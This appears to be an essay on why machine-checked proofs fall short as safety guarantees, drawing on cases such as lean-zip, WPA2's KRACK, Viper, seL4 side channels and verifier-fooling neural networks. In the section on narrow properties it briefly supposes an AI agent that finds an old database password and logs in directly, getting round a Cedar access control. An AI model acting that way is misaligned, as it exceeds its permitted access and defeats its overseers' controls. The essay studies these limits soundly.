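Defenders of formal proof can reply that statements are much shorter than proofs. The library of Lu and colleagues has about 450 lines of code for every target statement. If the kernel checks the proofs, people can spend all their time on the statements. This is an advantage over a long informal safety argument, where a reviewer also has to check every step.

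But a reviewer also has to read the definitions behind the theorem, down to ones they already trust. In the Navier–Stokes case, the theorem was two lines long, and the empty region came from a structure deeper in the definitions. Mathlib supplies many trusted definitions for mathematics, but *Formal Conjectures* still needed 251 files of additional definitions and lemmas. There is no comparable library of definitions for harm or loss of control.

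The reviewer also needs to know both Lean and the subject. A Lean expert may not know which conditions specialists leave unsaid, and a specialist may read 3/2 as one and a half where it means 1. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures needs a review by people with both kinds of knowledge. Contributors also write lemmas to test new definitions. These and the lemmas on the definitions' basic properties make up 36% of the collection.

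The project's most distinctive check is running automated provers on the statements to look for both proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, most reveal an error in the statement. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

Even this process leaves errors. The project has corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. About 48% misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis, and 35% came from misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers, sets and other objects. A later audit of 100 statements found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

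Three weakened statements in 100 is encouraging, but the share among proved statements is probably higher, because weakened statements are easier to prove. If a prover proved all three and 30% of the other 97, about one in eleven of its proofs would be of a weakened statement. In addition, half of the audited statements were tests, textbook facts or basic properties, which are probably easier to state correctly than a safety claim about a new system.

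AI reviewers can help people find errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, caught 91% of the errors when it reasoned at length, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. That many false alarms would be a serious burden for a benchmark with thousands of problems. For one important safety theorem, people can investigate every alarm, and the 9% of errors that the model missed matter more.

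It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. Rute recommends agreeing on files that contain only the theorem to prove, which can serve as comparator's trusted statement. Reviewers can then finish checking the statement without knowing which version is provable, though they may still miss a property that nobody thought to specify.

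## Whether the specification covers what people need

A specification can differ from what its author intended, as in the lemma where 3/2 rounded down to 1, or it can match the author's intention and still omit something people need. Comparing the formal statement with the author's intention can reveal only the first problem.

The specification "the car stops within 11 m" leaves out the car behind. Even if all the definitions and hypotheses are right, hard braking can still cause a rear-end collision. Noticing this takes someone who thinks about traffic, because reading the Lean file more closely won't reveal it.

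### Zave and Jackson's formula

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification relates to what people want from a machine. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) distinguishes the machine that engineers build from the environment in which they install it. Requirements concern the environment, and Zave writes that for requirements it is "the only thing". For example, the owner of a lift wants it to stop level with the floor, and cares about the software only as a means to that.

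Their formula is

D, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition that people want the machine to bring about in the environment. D is the set of domain assumptions, which describe how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does. S is the machine's specification, which may refer only to what the machine shares with the environment, such as the sensor readings it receives and the commands it sends. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from D and S by logic alone.

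In Jackson's lift, the software cannot observe the lift's position directly. A sensor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on leaves the lift 0.25 inches below the floor. If worn parts let the lift coast for 10 inches, it stops 1.75 inches above the floor, although the software still meets its specification.

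So far, the machine in the stopping-distance example has been the whole car. Jackson lets engineers draw the boundary elsewhere. If they build only the braking software, the brakes and the road belong to the environment.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| D | The car drives at 10 m/s or less towards a stationary obstacle, from more than 12 m away. The distance sensor never reads more than the true distance. The brakes take hold within 0.05 s of a command, the car does not speed up before they do, and they then slow it at 5 m/s² or more until it stands still. |
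| S | Whenever the sensor reads 12 m or less, the software sends the braking command within 0.05 s and keeps sending it. |
| R | The car stops before it reaches the obstacle. |

By the time the car is 12 m from the obstacle, the sensor reads 12 m or less. The software takes at most 0.05 s to send the command and the brakes take at most another 0.05 s to respond, so the total delay is at most 0.1 s. The car then needs at most 11 m to stop, which leaves at least a metre to spare.

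A proof assistant can check this derivation, and a second proof can show that the program meets S. The formula also splits the old hypothesis h₂, a delay of at most 0.1 s, into a requirement that the programmers must meet and an assumption about the brakes that somebody must check by measurement.

No proof assistant can check that D is true or that R is what people want. D is false on the wet road. If a running child replaces the stationary obstacle, D is false again, and R is also too weak, because a child can run into a car that has already stopped. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, therefore gives two questions for validation: whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant properties of the environment. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call the formula the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in their course slides, *A reference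 model for requirements engineering*, but checking the entailment is verification.

If D lacks an assumption that the derivation needs, the proof cannot be completed, as happened without h₀. But omitting a requirement from R only makes the proof easier, so a failed proof will never reveal the omission. For example, software that keeps the brakes on all day satisfies both S and R in the table, because R does not require the car to travel anywhere.

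Jackson insists that the formula is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if D and S hold, then R holds" can be true merely because of some further fact, such as that the car only ever drives on an empty test track. It would then be one more claim about the environment that needs evidence. An author could also add the implication to D, and R would then follow in one step. The kernel would accept that proof, but the new assumption would contain everything doubtful about the brakes and the road.

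### A compressor that does not compress

In 2026 AI agents produced lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, wrote in lecture slides that May that they had "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under one gigabyte and at every compression level. There is no sign of a mis-statement here. But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies the theorem too:

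```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

The proof is the single word `rfl`, which Lean accepts because the two sides are equal by definition. The real lean-zip does compress and has further proofs about its data format and checksums, so the example shows a gap in this theorem, not a fault in the program.

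Requiring the output to always be shorter than the input would make the specification impossible to satisfy. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and decompression could not return both. People need compression to shrink the files they actually have, and whether it does depends on those files, so somebody has to measure it.

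The theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, which matters because people open archives from strangers. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers show a later version of the theorem, in which the user sets a maximum output size and any data within that limit is intact after being compressed and decompressed. A decompressor that ignored the limit would also satisfy this version.

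In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, almost 106 million runs in all, and found two faults.

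One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requests that much memory without comparing the number with the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The ordinary `unzip` program makes the comparison and handles such a file without trouble. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive reader, so the proofs did not rule out the crash.

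The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes, but the program could write far more data than that. A more complete specification of lean-zip would not have removed this fault, because its proofs assumed the runtime was correct. In Zave and Jackson's terms, that assumption was a false one in D. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

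Claude found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip's own Lean source. This result is only partly due to the theorems. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, attributed it to Lean's type system, which also protects unverified Lean code.

### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. A device and an access point first agree on a fresh key in a handshake, then use it to encrypt what they send. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved the handshake secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, and then read traffic the key should have protected.

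The cryptographer Matthew Green (2017) writes in *Falling through the KRACKs* that the 2005 proof seems to be correct. The proof established that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages, and the key did stay secret during the new attack. But the proof did not cover when a device installs the key. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, describe the 2005 arguments as proof sketches. A proof assistant would not accept these as they stand, but a machine-checked proof of the same properties would also not have covered when the key is installed.

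Other researchers had proved WPA2's encryption secure, provided that devices follow a certain rule when they use a key. This rule was a domain assumption for the encryption and should have been a requirement on the handshake, but apparently nobody made it one. Green writes that people had studied each part closely in isolation but not the two connected together.

Green excuses them on the grounds that the number of cases to analyse grows exponentially as parts are added. A reader commented under his post that a combined proof would have been easy and would have exposed the bug. Later work by Cremers and colleagues suggests that it was feasible but not easy. Their model covers the handshake, the encryption and several other mechanisms from a standard of more than 3,000 pages. They also had to drop the common simplifying assumption that nobody can break the encryption without the key, because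 it rules out the attack. The model reproduces the attack when the security patches are left out, and the automated prover Tamarin proves that, with suitable patches, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

According to conference slides by Cremers (2020), the model contains seven state machines, which describe step by step how devices carry out the standard's major mechanisms. This detail was worthwhile because informal reasoning had already failed once. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued that their first countermeasures would work, but a year later they found variants of the attack that bypassed those countermeasures.

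### Why "no harm" is harder to specify

For lean-zip and WPA2, people could state the main requirements in terms that a computer can represent. "The original data comes back" compares two strings of bytes, and "the attacker never learns the key" is about messages and keys. Once researchers understood the gap in WPA2, they could add the missing behavior to a formal model. Someone who wants to prove that an AI system does no harm has to first define what counts as harm.

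A formal term for something in the world needs a rule, in ordinary language, for recognizing that thing. Jackson calls this rule a designation. "x is the mother of y" is a poor rule because it is unclear whether it includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers, while "x is the genetic mother of y" is clear in nearly every case. Some everyday words have no good rule. Jackson advises against using "flight" as a basic term in airline software because people cannot say whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two legs on different planes make one flight or two.

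"Harm" is much harder to designate than "flight". A surgeon injures a patient to help them, and a true diagnosis can cause great distress. People who know all the facts still disagree about whether such cases count as harm, but a designation has to settle them in advance. Jackson adds that a claim about a system can be no more accurate than the match between the claim's formal terms and reality.

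Harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. A car that never moves injures nobody on the road, but it does not take anyone to hospital either. A system that does nothing would meet a specification that ignores such failures to help, but no system could meet one that counts them all as harm.

What people need may also depend on things the machine cannot sense. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to formalize, but no program can do it with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot tell passengers apart. Similarly, an AI system that answers questions about medicines only receives and sends text, so it cannot detect who takes the pills or how many. Deriving "nobody comes to harm" from a specification of its answers requires domain assumptions about how people act on them, and these may fail if people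 change their habits once they have the system.

Someone writing the proof could simply assume that nobody comes to harm as long as every answer passes a certain filter. If the specification S is that every answer passes the filter, and the requirement R is that nobody comes to harm, then R follows immediately and the kernel accepts the proof. The proof is empty because its writer has assumed that the filter prevents harm. Jackson warns against such proofs by distinguishing entailment from implication. Any proposal that needs a formal specification of safety has this risk, including those for guaranteed safe AI.

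### What narrow properties offer

Proving things about software is still worthwhile, because many useful properties are narrow enough to specify well. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, comes with a proof that a request is denied if any rule forbidding it applies, whatever the other rules permit. De Moura's other examples include a proof by Jonathan Protzenko of Google that one array access in an image decoder always stays within the array. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests proving an upper limit on the liability created by a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically.

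The terms in these properties refer to things inside the machine or at its boundary, so they need few debatable designations. Omissions are also less dangerous, because nobody would take "this array access stays in bounds" for a promise that the whole decoder is safe. "We have proved this protocol secure" invites that mistake, and *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the software verification company Galois, warns researchers against such summaries. It describes the WPA2 proofs as deliberately narrow and says a precise account of what they covered would have helped others decide where to look next. Formal analysis had also caught a problem in an early version of WPA2, which led to a better standard.

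Narrow proofs are also becoming quick to produce. OpenAI needed 17 hours to check its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, whereas Cook estimates from an old rule of thumb that people would have needed about 130,000 working hours. An anonymous reader replied that the hard part is now deciding what to prove, though quicker proofs also make it easier to revise a specification and try again.

A set of narrow theorems still establishes a broad requirement only when combined with domain assumptions. Suppose a company uses Cedar to keep an AI agent out of its customer database. If the company has written the right rule, Cedar's theorem guarantees that Cedar will refuse the agent's request, however it is worded. But the customers' data is safe from the agent only if every route to the database goes through Cedar. An agent that finds the database password in an old file can log in directly, without sending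 Cedar a request.

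## Whether the model matches the system that runs

A proof can show that a design satisfies its specification, but the machine people run may not match the design. In lecture slides on formal verification, Harrison (2008) draws a chain of four items: the actual requirements, the formal specification, the design model and the actual system. A proof connects only the specification and the design model. The attack on WPA2 exploited a gap between the requirements and the specification. A gap between the design model and the actual system can cause an accident even if the specification is perfect.

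On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were in fact reflecting off the moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, sees no reason to think a correctness proof would have prevented the false alarm. The program worked as its designers intended, but they had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of a formal specification too.

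### An argument in five steps

Smith and the philosopher James Fetzer turned this kind of failure into a general argument about proofs. Its most defensible version has five steps:

1. A proof establishes facts about mathematical objects.
2. A running system is a physical object.
3. A proof therefore tells people how the system will behave only if the mathematical objects represent it accurately.
4. Whether they do is an empirical question, which takes observation to answer.
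5. So no proof establishes by itself how a running system will behave.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argues that the word "program" covers two things. One is an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove theorems about. The other is a program in a computer's memory, which has physical effects only if the hardware works. On this view, programs are not an exception to the first two steps, even though the text of a program is precise enough to reason about and is also what the computer runs.

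The third step matters because every model leaves things out. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal. A bicycle contains too little metal, so its rider may wait a long time for a green light. The designers had to ignore most facts about road users to build anything at all, but they also left out bicycles, which the light needed to detect.

On the fourth step, Smith points out that model theory, a branch of logic, studies how descriptions relate to models, not how models relate to the world. Simulation has the same limit. A simulated missile attack runs inside a model, and if that model leaves out the moon, no number of simulated attacks will reveal the omission. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and say instead that a proof shows "relative consistency" between a program and a specification.

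### Fetzer's conclusion and the replies

Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion, that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) describes the outraged letters that followed. In one of the calmer ones, W. R. Bevier, M. K. Smith and W. D. Young summarized Fetzer as holding that people have little to gain and much to lose from seeking guarantees that do not exist. Fetzer called the summary reasonable, as long as its first premise, that verification aims at a mathematical guarantee, described what the field's supporters believed.

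Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, claimed that people can in principle use deduction alone to work out, from a program's text, all the consequences of executing it. Barwise quoted the sentence, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words do not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and deduction applies only to the description.

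Bevier and colleagues argued that if a proof goes down to the level of logic gates, the remaining assumption is that a physical AND gate behaves like the Boolean function "and". They considered the gap between the two small enough to ignore, and added that anyone who denies all useful relations between them has to give up physics as well. John Dobson and Brian Randell accused supporters of verification of overselling it, and its critic Fetzer of confusing what makes a program work with people's evidence that it will. In their view, nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, but a proof can show that certain kinds of error are impossible.

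None of these replies denies the fifth step. Barwise accepts it too and argues that it applies to all of applied mathematics. Astronomers cannot prove that a satellite will follow its calculated orbit, yet they have good reasons to trust the calculation. Barwise calls the mistake of treating a model as the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". People who avoid the mistake can still ask how good the evidence for a particular model is.

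Barwise thinks the match between model and system is better than usual for computers, because engineers designed the machine and know how it works, but much worse for a computer's surroundings. A model of the users may have to include what they believe about the program, what they want, and whether they can handle a mouse quickly. Barwise writes that modeling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. This seems to be the right way to limit the argument, and it is a problem for proofs about AI systems that deal with people all day, because those proofs need the kind of model that Barwise found hardest.

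Paulson (2025) objects in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. But testing cannot replace proofs either. An experienced driver can predict from a short test drive how a car will handle a steep hill. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A test drive checks the real car, but only with the leaves on the road that day, while a proof covers every number of leaves, provided that the model includes them.

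### The Viper processor

Viper was a microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. A British defence laboratory designed it in the 1980s and wanted it formally verified from the start. It had a very simple design and stopped whenever it detected an error in its own state. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, a defence minister expected Viper to go into critical military equipment from the early 1990s.

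Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge carried out the Viper proofs with the proof assistant HOL. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) explains what the proofs covered. The designers had described Viper at several levels, each more detailed than the one above.

| Level | What it describes | What Cohn had proved |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | How each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers | Served as the standard for the levels below |
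| Major state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Agreement with the top-level specification |
| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the signals between them | What each instruction does in this model, but not that this agrees with the top-level specification |
| Gate-level design | The logic gates | Nothing. One of the designers had checked it by simulation |

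Agreement between the upper two levels does not show that Viper does arithmetic correctly. Both levels use the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof does not depend on what the symbol stands for, so it would also hold for a Viper that subtracted whenever it should add.

Cohn found minor errors in both of these levels, but the chips did not have them. Production of the chips had begun before Cohn started on the major state model, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. The proof therefore improved only the description of Viper. The manufacturers could just as easily have introduced a fault that was absent from the description, and no proof about the description would have found it.

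Cohn also mistakenly swapped the names of two lines while translating the designers' block diagram into logic. The proof assistant derived plausible results from the faulty version. Cohn noticed the swap much later, during an unsystematic inspection.

The proofs also did not cover resets. An operator can reset Viper from outside, but the top-level specification does not include resets, so Cohn had to assume that none occurs while the processor is carrying out an instruction. A chip that reset incorrectly would still have met the specification.

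The advertising omitted these limits. One brochure promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification, and another text claimed a proof for the gate-level design. Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level. *User threatens court action over MoD chip* (1990) reports that Viper's first commercial user, an Australian company developing a control system for railway signals and crossings, threatened to sue for misrepresentation. Brock and Hunt (1990) found in *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* that nobody had completed the verification. MacKenzie (1991) argues in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof".

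Cohn guessed that a design verified at such an abstract level did not yet make a very hazardous system significantly safer than any other design would. She blamed the weak links between designers, verifiers and manufacturers as much as the proofs, and recommended that all three groups work from one formal description. That would have closed part of the gap between Viper's model and the chip, because any error in the model would also have appeared in the chip.

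### A singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations

Nobody disputes the derivation or the formal statement of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem in the way that people disputed the claims about Viper, so it shows more cleanly what a flawless proof leaves open. The equations are

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −∇p + νΔv + f, with ∇·v = 0.

Here v is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an external force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The second states that the density stays constant.

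*Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) restates the theorem. For every viscosity ν > 0, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region for a limited time, that sets a fluid at rest in motion so that its maximum speed becomes unbounded as t approaches 1. The motion is smooth at all times before t = 1, and its total energy stays below a fixed limit.

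A fluid's speed can grow without limit while its energy stays limited, because the fast region shrinks. A ball of fluid with radius r and speed 1/r has energy proportional to r³ · (1/r)² = r, which falls to zero along with the radius. OpenAI's solution is a long, thin vortex, but it relies on a similar trade-off.

The speed of the fluid in the theorem grows without limit, which cannot happen in real water. The equations assign a velocity to every point, even at scales smaller than the distance between water molecules, about 0.3 nanometres. They also hold the density constant, which is a good approximation only at speeds far below that of sound, about 1,500 m/s in water.

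OpenAI mentions the molecules and says that, after the breakdown, one would have to track each particle individually. Some physicists think the equations fail earlier, at scales where water still behaves like a fluid. Viscosity is the average effect of molecular collisions, which also cause small random motions that the equations omit. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) calls the equations physically inconsistent for this reason and says their solutions have no fundamental physical significance. According to *Thermal Fluctuations in the Dissipation Range of Homogeneous Isotropic Turbulence* (2021), the random motions can dominate at lengths comparable to the Kolmogorov length, roughly the size of the smallest eddies in a turbulent flow.

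Adding a random term to the equations gives a better model for these scales. However, *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise* (2021) recommends it only above a minimum length and warns that extreme turbulent events could make even this model fail locally.

Combined with the observation that water never moves faster than light, the theorem implies that the equations do not describe water exactly under every smooth force. They allow only one smooth motion of finite energy from rest under a given force, and under OpenAI's force that motion would exceed the speed of light before t = 1. A Lean file with one axiom that water always obeys the equations exactly and another that it never exceeds the speed of light would therefore contain a contradiction, and the axiom about the equations would be the false one. Pedram Hassanzadeh, an expert on fluid dynamics, makes the same inference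 in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*. If an equation has a singularity, he says, "there is some physics that is missing".

The force is also very unusual. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) explains that the construction starts with the desired flow, rather than with a physical source such as gravity or a propeller, and takes the force to be whatever is left over when that flow is put into the equation. This force is smooth but not analytic. An analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere else, so a force that vanishes outside a bounded region cannot be analytic unless it is zero everywhere. The paper proves that flows of this type do not break down when the force is analytic, which includes the case of no force at all. The unforced case interests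 most experts more, and Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers it the main problem and still unsolved.

No instrument could distinguish OpenAI's force from an analytic one that is close enough to it. Such an analytic force would still drive the fluid in the equations past any finite speed chosen in advance, because a small change in the force has only a small effect on the flow while the flow is smooth. Whether the speed becomes infinite therefore depends on a property of the force that nobody can measure. A theorem about whether the speed passes 2,000 m/s would be easier to compare with an experiment, because the answer doesn't depend on that property.

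Engineers have lost little from the result. In Kovac (2026), *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Florian Schaefer of New York University says that the equations have a "regime of validity" in which they describe the physics well enough. Engineers found that regime by comparing calculations with real flows, and they still do. Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence company, estimates that a new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, with about half of both going into physical prototypes and wind tunnels. Beroz blames this on poor simulation software.

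A theorem with the opposite result would have needed the same tests. If OpenAI had proved that the equations never break down, the proof would not have shown that real water stays smooth at scales where the equations leave out its random motions. Safety proofs usually reach this kind of reassuring result. People have less reason to question their models, because "nothing goes wrong" does not look absurd the way infinite speed does.

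### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Software offers more direct evidence, since researchers can search a verified program for bugs and see where they are. A distributed system runs on several computers and has to keep its data consistent even if messages get lost or machines crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

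| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | Chapar's proof assumed that no message arrives twice, but its code used a network protocol that allows duplicates |
| Specifications | 3 | IronFleet's specification did not ensure that the system carries out each client request only once |
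| Verification tools | 2 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Finding no protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs work. Such bugs often depend on a rare order of messages and crashes, which makes them very hard to find by testing, and developers of comparable unverified systems do report them. The result does not show that the protocols were free of bugs, and three research prototypes are not enough to establish how common such bugs are elsewhere.

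Most of the 16 bugs occurred where verified code met unverified code, as with lean-zip's archive reader and runtime. The code on that boundary was only a small part of what the proofs relied on, so Fonseca and colleagues could aim tests at it. The testing tool they built detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

Paulson mentions a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified C compiler, where testers found bugs only in unverified parts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. They found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler but none in those of CompCert, which were verified.

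One of CompCert's few bugs came from its model of a processor. A certain instruction has room for a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor does not have. The proof was valid, but for a processor with longer instructions than the real one. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

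### The seL4 kernel and side channels

seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the part that controls the memory and decides what each program may access. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the proof, and the verification uncovered another 144. Few results show so plainly how much a proof can remove.

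The seL4 team also published what the proof assumed to be correct: the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware. A later proof about the compiled program removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the team still tests the code that the proof assumes to be right, kernel configurations that the proof does not cover, and timing. He said the team also tests verified code to confirm that the interface is the one they intended.

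In 2013 the team added a proof of confidentiality for ARM processors, which shows that the kernel can prevent one program from learning another's secrets. The model behind this proof describes memory and registers but not how long operations take. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs often share. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, let the other program run, and then time how long it takes to read that data again. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used, which may depend on a secret key. An indirect route like this is called a side channel.

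The team acknowledges in its list of assumptions that the model omits some channels of this kind, so the confidentiality theorem covers only those in the model. The omission looked much more serious after January 2018, when researchers disclosed the Meltdown and Spectre attacks. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and execute them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache. On many Intel processors, Meltdown used such traces to let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. The Intel version of seL4 was also vulnerable, and its developers had to change how it arranges memory.

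No theorem about seL4 turned out to be false. The confidentiality proof did not cover Intel processors, and on any processor it covered only the channels in the model. Even the assumption that the hardware works correctly held in its ordinary sense, because no part was broken. The processors computed the results specified in their manuals, which contained no guarantees about traces in the cache. An engineer who took "the hardware works correctly" to cover every property that matters for security would have checked for faulty chips and missed those traces.

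A more detailed model could include the cache, but manufacturers keep much of how a processor works internally secret. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, changed seL4 to divide up the shared caches and reset other parts of the processor when it switches between programs. This closed many timing channels, but others stayed open because the processors offered no way to reset all of the hidden state that one program leaves for the next.

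### Neural networks and rounding errors

seL4's model excluded cache timing from the start. With neural networks, the mismatch can be in the arithmetic. A common goal is to prove that a network is robust around a given image, meaning that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the label the network assigns. Many verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, treat the network as a function on the real numbers. But a computer runs the network with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after nearly every operation.

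Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its operations. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A chip that computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that computes (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gets the right answer, 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to construct counterexamples. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just certify the network as robust around it. Then they searched the permitted changes for one that left two labels almost tied. From there, they made tiny further changes until rounding errors caused the running network to give the image a different label, even though it was still within the certified range.

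These counterexamples occur only when the top scores are nearly tied. If a proof shows that the right label leads by some margin, and someone has established that rounding cannot shift the scores by that much, then rounding cannot change the label. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so a modest margin may be enough.

A network's author can make these differences large on purpose. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behavior in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. As the sum above shows, part of a network can yield 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on a particular chip, and the network can use that result to switch to a completely different set of labels.

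Some of these verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations. They compute a lower and an upper bound for each value and round outwards, so the exact result always lies between them. But the value the chip computes can fall outside these bounds. A verifier that adds in the second order gets 1 for both bounds, while the chip that adds from left to right gets 0.

The solution is to prove the theorem about the floating-point program, including the order in which it adds numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. The proof also covers only one way of running the network, and some graphics processors do not add in the same order every time. If a company verifies a network on one machine and later moves it to a faster one, the network may compute a different function even though its weights are the same.

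## Idealizations in formalized alignment results

An idealization is a modeling assumption that people know is false of the real case but adopt to make it tractable. For example, some verifiers treat a neural network's arithmetic as exact. Theorems about AI alignment contain many idealizations because they are about preferences, honesty and human judgement, which nobody can measure as precisely as a car's brakes.

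### Exact hypotheses and error terms

A theorem can apply to nothing real even when its hypothesis is very nearly true. If the stopping-distance theorem assumed a deceleration of exactly 5 m/s², it would cover no real car, not even one with better brakes, because no real car slows at exactly that rate. The hypothesis h₃ avoids this by requiring a deceleration of at least 5 m/s².

Another solution is to add an error term, which limits how far off the conclusion can be when the hypothesis is off by a given amount. If the deceleration is at least 5 − ε m/s², a car at 10 m/s with a delay of 0.1 s stops within 1 + 50/(5 − ε) metres. For ε = 0.1 that is about 11.2 m, so brakes 2% too weak add about 20 cm to the stopping distance.

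A small error in a theorem's hypothesis can have a large effect. It is a theorem that if every step of an argument is right, the conclusion is right. But if each step of a 1,000-step argument has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the steps are right is only 37%. For 10,000 steps it is below 0.005%. Someone who has only the exact theorem cannot tell whether a small error in its hypothesis will have a small effect, as with the brakes, or a large one, as with the long argument.

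Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Real people never have this. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces "know" at every level with "believe with probability at least p" and shows that the two people's probabilities can then differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 for p = 0.99. The repository for Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* has Lean files for Aumann's theorem and for a version with belief in place of knowledge, so formalizing a theorem does not require keeping its idealized hypothesis.

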